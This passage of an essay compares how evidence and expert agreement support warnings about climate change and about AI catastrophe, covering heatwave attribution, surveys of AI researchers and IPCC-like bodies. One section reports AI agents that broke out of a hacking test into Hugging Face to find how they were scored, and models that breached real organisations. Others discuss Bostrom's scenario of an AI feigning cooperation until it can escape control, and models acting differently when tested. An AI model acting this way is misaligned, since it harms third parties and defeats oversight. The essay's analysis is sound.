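Coxon ranks the two dangers the other way round. When he resigned, he wrote of AI that "No other human activity poses this level of danger," according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, told Harlan that AI poses the greater risk of ending humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, at 10 percent from AI and about 0.1 percent from climate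 change. Scientists now expect less warming than they once did, which makes his low figure for climate change easier to defend, but his figure for AI is a judgement.

Stokes and Ord disagree less than they seem to, because climate change can kill more people this year even if AI is likelier to kill everyone eventually. Stokes's evidence supports the claim about deaths this year, but she also called climate change an existential threat, and a heatwave that kills thousands doesn't show that warming could end humanity. Bill Gates wrote in 2025 that warming would not do so. Katherine Richardson, a University of Copenhagen scientist who studies the planet's limits, is less sure. She told Harlan that nearly all human progress since the Stone Age took place within a narrow range of temperatures, and that nobody knows whether people could thrive in a world two or three degrees warmer. She also said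 that people could lose control of the process, a warning advocates also give about AI.

The extreme outcome is hypothetical for both climate change and AI, but climate scientists have an advantage because they can show how much harm climate change already does.

### From carbon dioxide to a heat death

Scientists trace changes in the climate to their causes in two stages, detection and attribution. To detect a change, they show that it is larger than natural variation would produce. To attribute it, they work out how much each possible cause contributed.

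To estimate the human contribution to warming for the planet as a whole, climate scientists run models with only natural influences, such as the sun and volcanoes, then add human ones and compare the results with measured temperatures. The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated that people had caused about 1.07°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, while measured warming was about 1.06°C. The sun and volcanoes contributed between −0.1 and +0.1°C. A brighter sun would also have warmed the upper atmosphere, but the upper atmosphere has cooled, as expected if greenhouse gases are responsible.

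A single heatwave is harder, because heatwaves happened before anyone burned coal. Researchers usually proceed as follows:

1. They define the event, for example as the average temperature of the three hottest days over a given region.
2. They use weather records to estimate how likely such heat is in today's climate.
3. They estimate how likely it would be in a cooler climate, using older records, climate models or both.
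4. They compare the two probabilities, and the temperatures that equally rare events would reach in each climate.

In June 2026 a persistent area of high pressure trapped hot air over western Europe. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) covers the three hottest days and nights over the worst-affected area. The researchers concluded that such June temperatures would have been virtually impossible in 1976. The table shows their estimates of how a similar heatwave would have differed in the climates of two earlier years.

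| Climate of | Days | Nights |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 3.5°C cooler | About 2.4°C cooler |
| 2003 | About 2°C cooler, and such heat about 10 times less likely | About 1.3°C cooler, and such heat more than 100 times less likely |

Researchers can turn the probabilities into a share of the risk:

attributable share = 1 − p₀/p₁

Here p₁ is the chance of the event now and p₀ is its chance in the earlier climate. For the daytime heat, p₀/p₁ is about one tenth, so for every ten such heatwaves expected in today's climate, only about one would be expected in the climate of 2003. Warming since 2003 therefore accounts for about 90 percent of today's risk, which doesn't mean it supplied 90 percent of the heat.

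The longer trend makes the figures plausible. The globe warmed by a little over 1°C between 1976 and 2026, and the hottest days in western Europe have warmed about three times as fast, which comes to close to 3.5°C. Some of the extra European warming since the 1980s came from cleaner air, which lets more sunlight through.

A second study, *Anthropogenic climate change amplified the June 2026 Western European heatwave* (Zanchi, Holmberg and colleagues, 2026), used a different method, comparing days with similar pressure patterns from 1950–1987 and 1988–2025. The recent days were up to 2.5°C warmer. That is less than the 3.5°C estimate, but the middles of the two periods are only 38 years apart, and the study compared similar weather instead of similarly rare heat. It also found that a natural swing in Atlantic temperatures had probably helped to produce the high pressure but did not explain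 the warming.

Researchers estimate deaths from heat using a curve that shows how death rates change with temperature, which is roughly U-shaped because cold kills too. Insurance Journal's *Climate Change Led to At Least 16,500 Heat Deaths in Europe* (2025) explains that they compare the observed weather with simulations of a cooler climate and use the curve to estimate how many people would have died in each. They attribute the difference to climate change. Barnes, Konstantinoudis and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Near-real-time attribution of mortality to extreme heat* to estimate 24,404 excess deaths across 854 European cities in summer 2025, with a range of 21,968 to 26,806. They attributed almost 70 percent of these deaths to climate change.

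The share of heat-related deaths attributed to climate change varies widely. Carbon Brief's *How heat-related deaths are counted by scientists and public health authorities* cites research that attributed 506 of 735 heat-related deaths in Paris in the summer of 2003 to human influence on the climate, but only 64 of 315 in London. The share was 27 percent for a 2018 heatwave in Zurich and 11 to 15 percent for a 2021 heatwave in British Columbia. Blaming climate change for every death in a heatwave may therefore overstate its effect several times over.

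Even the number of dead is uncertain. By 28 June 2026 the World Health Organization had linked just over 1,300 deaths across Europe to the heat. EuroMOMO, a network that monitors mortality in about two dozen countries, estimated 14,260 deaths above normal in the week ending that day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The WHO's figure was provisional and may be too low, because a death certificate may list a heart attack without mentioning the heat that triggered it. EuroMOMO's figure covers deaths from all causes, so it may include some that the heat didn't cause.

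Warming's role in Stokes's other example is much less certain. On 26 August a flood killed more than 1,300 people in Nepal and Tibet, and thousands more were missing. *What can – and cannot – be said about global warming's role in the 2026 Himalayan floods* (Keating, McSweeney and colleagues, 2026) reports that the disaster began when bedrock under a glacier gave way and took the ice with it. Warming may have weakened the slope by thawing frozen ground and shrinking the glacier that supported it, and the collapse came during the hottest August days recorded at the site. Scientists agreed that warming makes such collapses more likely, but rock slopes in the Himalayas were also failing long before people changed the climate. When the article was written, on 8 September, nobody had published a formal attribution study, and Hausfather thought a definitive one might never be possible.

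### Does harm follow danger?

Climate deaths have not risen steadily with temperature. Heat killed about 70,000 people in Europe in 2003, more than 60,000 in 2022 and over 47,000 in 2023. The New Republic puts the toll of the first four heatwaves of 2026 at 35,000 or more, although the June heat was the worst on record in the region. These totals cover different periods and come from different methods, so the comparison is rough. One likely reason deaths have not grown with the heat is that people protected themselves. After 2003, for example, France set up heat alerts and plans to check on old people.

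This test is therefore looser than it first appears. If AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, harm from AI should grow as long as defences stay the same. Better defences could hide a growing danger, and worse ones could make a constant danger appear to grow.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI says it did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

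Fortune (2026) called the incident a tangible example of how AI can "go rogue" and do what would be a crime if a person did it. The incident is good evidence that agents can cross a boundary without instructions, cooperate on a large scale, and go unrecognised for days by the company running them. Before July, someone could reasonably have called all of that speculation. But the agents were pursuing a high score on a test that people had set, and the company contained them once it understood what had happened. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires AI systems to do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and this attack did far less. It also doesn't show whether a more capable system would pursue any goal beyond its score, or could keep going after people tried to stop it.

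Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that a malicious software package made by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Testers expect a model to attack something in a cybersecurity test, but these attacks went beyond the intended targets. The incidents show that the models can break into real systems and that a careful company can make mistakes in setting up such tests. They provide little evidence of what the models would do in ordinary use.

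AI has also already killed people. The Spectator's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) opens with a Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July, killing three civilians. People had sent the drone there, but an onboard chip chose the final target. Stokes's word "hypothetical" therefore doesn't fit all harm from AI. But the drone did roughly what its makers built it to do, so the case is a reason to worry about weapons and the people who launch them. It is almost no evidence about whether people could lose control of AI.

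Nobody can yet do for these incidents what World Weather Attribution did for the heatwave, because there is no long record to compare them with. Companies now run far more agents than they did two years ago, and they test hacking ability more often. If a company runs ten times as many agents and has ten times as many break-ins, each agent is no more likely to break in than before. Reported incidents also rise when companies become more willing to disclose them. The 2026 cases all involved recent, capable models, and an early chatbot could not have hacked anything. This shows that more capable systems can do more damage, which skeptics do not deny. The dispute is over whether systems will do it against their makers' wishes, and how often.

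AI researchers have an advantage over climate scientists, who can't rerun the summer of 2026 on a planet without coal and have to simulate it. Testers can give the same task to an old model and a new one, or to the same model with and without a safeguard, and count how often each does something it isn't allowed to do. This would give a ratio like the one for heatwaves, and it would not depend on how many agents a company was running. But it would cover only behaviour in tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

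### A process or an event

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more philosophical reason for trusting climate warnings over AI ones. Its author, then an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, points out that each addition of carbon dioxide warms the planet a little more, with no particular level at which climate change begins, and that scientists can already observe this process. Many people who expect an AI apocalypse predict a sudden break in history, and the author thinks this puts them closer to evangelicals who expect the end times than to climate scientists.

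The contrast is useful but too simple, because climate scientists also study sudden changes, such as a collapse of the Atlantic current, and Baum's gradual AI disaster involves no sudden break. The author recognises the second point and suggests thinking of AI as one more system that pursues a single value regardless of the consequences, which the author considers a real danger. That kind of danger should cause growing harm that researchers can track.

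The essay also relies on AI researchers' record of failed predictions. A British government report in 1973 described widespread disappointment with the field, and a Japanese project that cost $850 million ended in 1992. Those researchers expected too much progress too soon. Forecasters who followed METR's time horizons have recently underestimated progress, so this part of the argument is now less convincing.

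Advocates who expect a sudden catastrophe can reply that the visible-harm test would miss it. Climate change resembles a slow AI takeoff. Yampolskiy compares the fastest kind to 100 degrees of warming in a week, which would leave almost no period of moderate damage to measure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives another reason to expect no warning. A system with the goal of escaping human control would do best to cooperate until it was strong enough to succeed, so a safe system and a dangerous one would both behave well beforehand. Schliesser's *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (2026) adds that modern AI is opaque, meaning that people can't follow the steps between its input and its output fast enough to act on them. He thinks people therefore couldn't catch the threat in real time.

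These arguments may be right, but they make the claim harder to test and limit how much advocates can use the break-ins as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is heading for catastrophe. She also thinks a summer with break-ins like those of 2026 has an 80 percent chance of happening if it is and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. The break-ins should raise her estimate to about 18 percent, and a quiet summer should have lowered it to about 4 percent. If she thinks instead that catastrophe would come without warning, she would expect break-ins equally often either way, and her estimate should stay at 10 percent whether or not they happen. She can't count the break-ins as evidence for her view and treat a quiet summer as irrelevant.

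The break-ins are also weak evidence against Bostrom's scenario. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't wait until they were strong enough to succeed. If AI systems generally misbehave clumsily before they can do so effectively, people will get some warning. But a more cunning system would have been harder to catch, so the cases that come to light are the clumsy ones.

The history of climate science supports advocates up to a point. About a century passed between Arrhenius's calculation and the IPCC's finding of a human influence on the climate, and anyone who insisted on seeing harm first would have rejected a correct theory throughout. But physicists had laboratory evidence, and Plass and Revelle had predicted when the warming should become visible. If the world had not warmed by the early twenty-first century, that would have been strong evidence against their theory.

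Advocates who expect a sudden takeover could do something similar by naming what they expect to see first. An intelligence explosion needs AI systems that can do AI research with little human help, and METR has begun to measure progress toward that. Researchers studying the Atlantic current can't wait for a collapse either, so they look for signs that one is coming, such as the current taking longer to recover after each disturbance. The conditions for a sudden catastrophe can develop slowly, so advocates could say by what date they expect those conditions and what they would conclude if they hadn't appeared by then.

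### Two groups that barely meet

Few people apply the same test to warnings about climate change and warnings about AI. Schliesser, a philosopher, says that those who dread climate change and those who dread AI are two almost completely distinct groups, and he finds it peculiar that they interact so little. In many societies, he says, the public has come to associate the first group with the centre-left and the second with the libertarian right, though he doesn't think these associations are fixed.

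There are exceptions on both sides. McKibben and Robock signed the 2023 statement, and Hinton took both dangers seriously. The political labels are also less clear in the United States, where President Trump dismissed the AI warnings, saying they came from the same people who had recently predicted that climate change would end the world. But Schliesser's description fits the left fairly well. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman accuses people like himself, liberals who pride themselves on trusting science, of treating the AI threat as the right treated climate change: "The deniers are us." Calling them deniers is premature, but he is probably right that many people choose which warning to doubt by looking at who else believes it.

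Schliesser compares both groups with the eighteenth-century astronomers who feared that the solar system might be unstable. The fear faded when they found that the planets were more stable than people had thought. He thinks no likely discovery could similarly ease fears about climate change or AI, because people disagree over who should pay for climate change and how much risk to accept, and because AI systems may come to build their own successors. He is most pessimistic about the AI group's lack of interest in why the climate movement failed politically. He argues that making AI serve "our" aims requires people to agree on those aims, which is the kind of agreement that climate policy has repeatedly failed to reach.

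Some advocates hope that a serious but survivable accident would end the argument over AI. The Hugging Face attack did change the mood. Fortune reported that anxiety about AI had reached an all-time high, and cited the attack as one reason Coxon's warning spread further than earlier ones. Climate change gives less reason for optimism. Keating and colleagues report that, days after the flood in Nepal, some commentators seized on news of a bedrock failure and claimed that warming had played no part. One of them was Matthew Wielicki, whom the Trump administration had recently chosen to lead the US government's climate research programme.

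## Expert agreement and assessment bodies

Few people can check a climate model or an argument about how AI systems form goals, so most rely on experts and trust them more when they agree. Climate scientists have measured how much they agree, and they have a formal procedure for telling governments how sure they are. Several large surveys of AI researchers show a wide range of opinion, and some researchers have begun to copy the climate scientists' procedure.

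### What the 97 percent covers

The best-known measurement dates from 2013. John Cook, an Australian researcher who runs a website rebutting climate denial, had volunteers read the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011 that mentioned "global warming" or "global climate change". The volunteers rated whether each abstract accepted that people are causing the warming.

| Position | Abstracts |
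|---|---|
| Accepts | 3,896 |
| Rejects | 78 |
| Uncertain | 40 |
| Takes no position | 7,930 |

Of the abstracts that took a position, 97.1 percent accepted human-caused warming. Cook's team also asked the papers' authors to rate their own work. Only 14 percent replied, but their ratings gave almost the same share, 97.2 percent.

Critics can fairly object that Cook's team defined acceptance loosely. Only 64 abstracts stated explicitly that people had caused most of the warming, while 2,910 only implied some human influence, for instance by treating soil carbon storage as a way to limit climate change. Critics also often object that two-thirds of the abstracts took no position, but this is a weak objection because geologists don't argue for plate tectonics in every paper either.

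In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues repeated the exercise for papers published since 2012. They drew 3,000 at random from 88,125 and found that 2,718 were about the climate, of which four disputed human-caused warming. Agreement was 99.85 percent if papers with no position count as agreeing, a generous assumption, and still above 99 percent without those papers.

These studies measured agreement about the cause of the warming, not about how bad it will get. In 2024 the Guardian asked IPCC authors how much warming they expected this century. Of the 380 who replied, about three-quarters expected at least 2.5°C, and 6 percent thought the world would keep to 1.5°C. The answers depend on politics as well as physics, so there is little reason to expect 97 percent agreement.

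### How the IPCC reaches a finding

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, the Stanford researcher Bommasani (2025) describes the process as a model for AI researchers. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors by expertise while balancing regions, institutions and disciplines. The authors reach agreement by discussion instead of voting, and outside reviewers comment on the drafts. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications and addressed about 78,000 review comments.

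The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two fixed vocabularies to report how sure it is of its findings. Confidence runs from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how well studies agree. Where the IPCC can estimate a probability, "likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "extremely likely" at least 95 percent.

Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line. They can propose new wording, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the evidence. A government finds it awkward to dismiss a sentence that its own delegates have approved.

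Bommasani concedes that under this procedure, authors who need to agree tend to concentrate on quantified expected outcomes and may play down extreme ones. In 2007 the IPCC projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century, but left out the possibility that ice would flow off Greenland and Antarctica much faster, because researchers didn't know how to estimate it. Many of them considered this the most worrying part of the problem. An IPCC for AI would face the same difficulty immediately, since, as Bommasani notes, AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

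### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so they predate the break-ins and most of the systems that people now worry about. According to the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the group wrote to 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent answered, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

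One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the same question in the 2023 round. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three wordings of the latest question, 51 percent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave a chance of at least 25 percent.

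Tegmark claimed in 2023 that half of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction. That figure matches the result of one question that 162 people answered in the 2022 survey, but another wording in the same survey produced a median of 5 percent. The latest survey supports his claim much better than the 2022 survey did.

Low response rates make all these figures uncertain. In the latest round, 1,489 people answered the extinction questions. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't answer, the share of all invited researchers who would give at least 10 percent could be anywhere from 4 to 96 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but people's reasons for not taking part could bias the result in either direction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined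 to take part after reading the 2023 questions, objecting that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. On the other hand, Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the surveys' method.

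Like the AI Impacts survey, Cook's survey of authors had a low response rate. But his team could compare the replies with the papers' abstracts, and the two matched. AI Impacts has no similar check because few AI papers take a position on extinction.

The answers also change with the wording. Researchers in the latest survey put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task better than people would need another 56 years to be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a wider gap in the 2023 survey, of more than 69 years. If researchers' forecasts about their own field depend this much on wording, their extinction estimates are probably no more reliable.

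Estimates depend even more on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question, and the mean answer was 50.5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who go to such events are mostly interested in the subject already. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk in the period to 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 percent, others called it low and the evidence very weak, and a further group said nobody knows enough to give a number.

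Climate scientists have also given individual estimates, and theirs were much closer together. In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 leading climate scientists. All but one gave central estimates of climate sensitivity between roughly 1.5 and 4°C, a range spanning a factor of about three, and the exception was well under 1°C. Yampolskiy puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, puts it below 1 percent.

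AI experts agree more about less extreme outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts considered 24 risks and judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. Even so, the estimates are high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap, so the implied probability is lower. Unlike the extinction estimates, these estimates can be checked within a few years.

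The same experts differed widely when they had to name their three greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 26.8 percent chose them, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

### Why the experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed experts to find out why their views differ. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people control, and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others saw future AI as an agent that may slip out of control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

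The clusters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Overall, 77 percent held this view, although 43 percent also thought such risks were generally overstated. The two views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

Field attributes the split to many skeptics not knowing the safety literature. Among his respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the term. It is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to stay switched on and gather resources. The abstract reports that only 21 percent had heard of it, but in the paper's breakdown that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

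The evidence for this explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field partially tested the explanation by giving each participant a short text to read, in some cases a well-known argument for worrying about AI, and then asking the questions again. Opinions barely changed. A few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind, but some change would be likely if ignorance were the main obstacle.

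Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Opposing speakers rarely disputed current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree on what today's systems can do and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The host chose the guests, so the counts are weak evidence of opinion in the field. The kind of disagreement is still informative, because evidence could in principle settle a dispute over causes and forecasts, unlike a conflict of values.

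### Whose agreement counts

Yampolskiy treats the AI safety community's view as the scientific consensus. He compares this to cancer, where people listen to oncologists, not business executives. He also thinks AI researchers have a conflict of interest, because their careers depend on building AI unhindered. That may be true, but safety researchers have an interest too, since their funding depends on people believing in the danger.

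Yampolskiy records that the AI profession once reached a collective view opposite to his own. In 2009 a panel convened by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. AI has changed so much since then that the panel's opinion carries little weight today, but anyone who had relied on expert agreement in 2009 would have dismissed warnings about these risks.

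The results of climate surveys also depend on who counts as an expert. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported that 82 percent of about 3,000 Earth scientists thought human activity was a significant cause of rising temperatures. Among climatologists who published mainly on climate change, 75 of 77 agreed. The pattern in Field's survey looks similar. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But the survey included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme for people who want to work on AI safety.

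The climatologists' agreement is persuasive because outsiders could test their work. The physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the temperature records, set up a team at Berkeley to reanalyse them, partly funded by a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch. By 2012 his team had confirmed the warming, and Muller announced that people were causing almost all of it. An outsider who distrusts the AI safety community has no comparable dataset to reanalyse.

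Journalists decide who counts as an expert whenever they choose someone to interview. An October 2026 article in Prospect complained that reporters had hardly questioned the warnings of Coxon and Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, on the assumption that the people who make a technology know best. When Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Emily Bender, quoted in the article, criticised "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks reporters believe industry insiders, whether they praise AI or fear it, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

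She has a point that the question calls for several kinds of expertise. Building a language model teaches someone little about pandemics, military command or whether a machine can have desires. A good assessment of Carlsmith's six premises would need engineers for some and political scientists for others. By the same reasoning, a linguist or a mathematician has authority on only part of the question.

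High estimates do not come only from insiders. The AI Impacts survey sampled published researchers and probably underrepresented the leading companies, yet half of the respondents gave at least 10 percent. The question had no deadline and included disempowerment, so their claim was weaker than Hubinger's, but the result still counts against the view that the worry comes mainly from the industry.

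Some insiders share the distrust. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encourages viewers to be suspicious because an AI company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that they don't represent the companies' staff.

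### Copies of the IPCC

In October 2023, Hassabis called for a body like the IPCC (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). He told the Guardian that he would start with an international scientific body that published reports, and later add a joint research centre for AI safety, like CERN, and perhaps inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

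The closest thing to his first step is the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain about a week later. Its first full edition came out in early 2025, with contributions from 96 experts and support from 30 countries. It differs from the IPCC's reports in two ways that make it faster. Governments comment on the text but don't approve it line by line, and its writers may use work that has not been peer reviewed if they judge it original, influential and open about its methods. They need this freedom because much of the evidence about the newest systems comes from company documents.

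The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February 2026. The report considered it plausible that by 2030 AI progress could slow or level off, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research. That range resembles the IPCC's set of emissions scenarios, but the report could not calculate the danger that follows from each one.

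The report can establish what tests have shown and where evidence is missing, but not how likely a catastrophe is in 2035. A politician who claims that today's models can already escape human control, or that they pose no risks, has to explain why a large international group of experts concluded otherwise.

The United Nations General Assembly also created a panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and produce an annual summary that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. Their first findings, published in 2026, included the doubling time for AI agents' tasks and a warning of possible catastrophic harm. The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, so it can't assess autonomous weapons, although weapons were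 part of the Delphi experts' leading concern.

Its other weakness is political. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, voted against. A month earlier, the Trump administration had announced that it was leaving the IPCC. When governments approve a text line by line, it gains authority only with those that take part.

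### Did climate scientists disagree at first?

Bommasani thinks the existing bodies collect evidence well, but that nobody has the job of bringing AI researchers to agreement. He proposes that NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, take this on by setting up a permanent working group, inviting papers that try to resolve disputes, and holding debates with surveys before and after. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, so it could claim to represent the field better than a small panel. He admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money but thinks its conflict-of-interest rules could deal with that, though critics like Bender would probably be harder to satisfy.

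Bommasani responds to the objection that AI researchers are too divided by arguing that the climate scientists who built a consensus through the IPCC "also vehemently disagreed" and overcame their disagreements through sustained effort. He gives no source for this, though the IPCC's successive findings on recent warming support part of it.

| Report | What the IPCC concluded |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural |
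| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years |
| 2007 | Very likely |
| 2013 | People extremely likely caused most of the warming since 1951 |
| 2021 | Human influence is unequivocal |

Climate scientists agreed early on that carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Their fierce arguments were mostly over whether the warming was already visible and how much of it people had caused. In 1979, a panel of nine scientists led by Jule Charney needed five days to agree on the effect of carbon dioxide. Thomas Peterson and colleagues later counted the papers from 1965 to 1979 that bore on the future climate, and found 44 that predicted warming, 7 that predicted cooling and 20 that took neither side. In 1990, the IPCC was certain that emissions would strengthen the greenhouse effect, though it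 was still unsure whether people had caused the warming so far. AI researchers disagree about the risk of catastrophe without a comparable set of findings that they all accept.

Climate scientists needed new results, as well as effort, to settle their disputes. From 1990 John Christy and Roy Spencer published satellite measurements showing almost no warming in the lower atmosphere, and for years doubters cited them against surface thermometer records. In 1998 and 2005 other researchers found that changes in the satellites' orbits had distorted the readings, and the corrected record also showed warming. The IPCC gave scientists a place to weigh such results, but the agreement came from the results. By contrast, Koçak and colleagues describe a project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months but converged very little.

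Bommasani's examples of what NeurIPS could settle are more modest than his comparison suggests. He wants researchers to agree on which tests of AI systems are reliable, and on whether laws should single out models by the computing power used to train them, as the Biden administration did with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Researchers can run experiments on both questions, and METR's trouble scoring models that cheat shows how much they need to agree on reliable tests.
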